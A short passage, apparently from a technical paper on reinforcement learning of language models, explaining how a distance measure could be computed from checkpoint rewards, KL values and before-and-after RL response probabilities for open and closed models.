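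For learned rewards, measuring the distance would take little more work. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had a reward and a KL for every checkpoint, and 10,000 scored reference responses per prompt from which to estimate log Z. These data would give a distance for each checkpoint, though probably one that is too low at small β. For reasoning models, the calculation needs the probabilities that the models before and after RL assign to the same correct responses, along with both models' accuracies. Outside researchers can do this for open-weight models whose developers also release the checkpoint from before RL, but only the developer can do it for a closed model.
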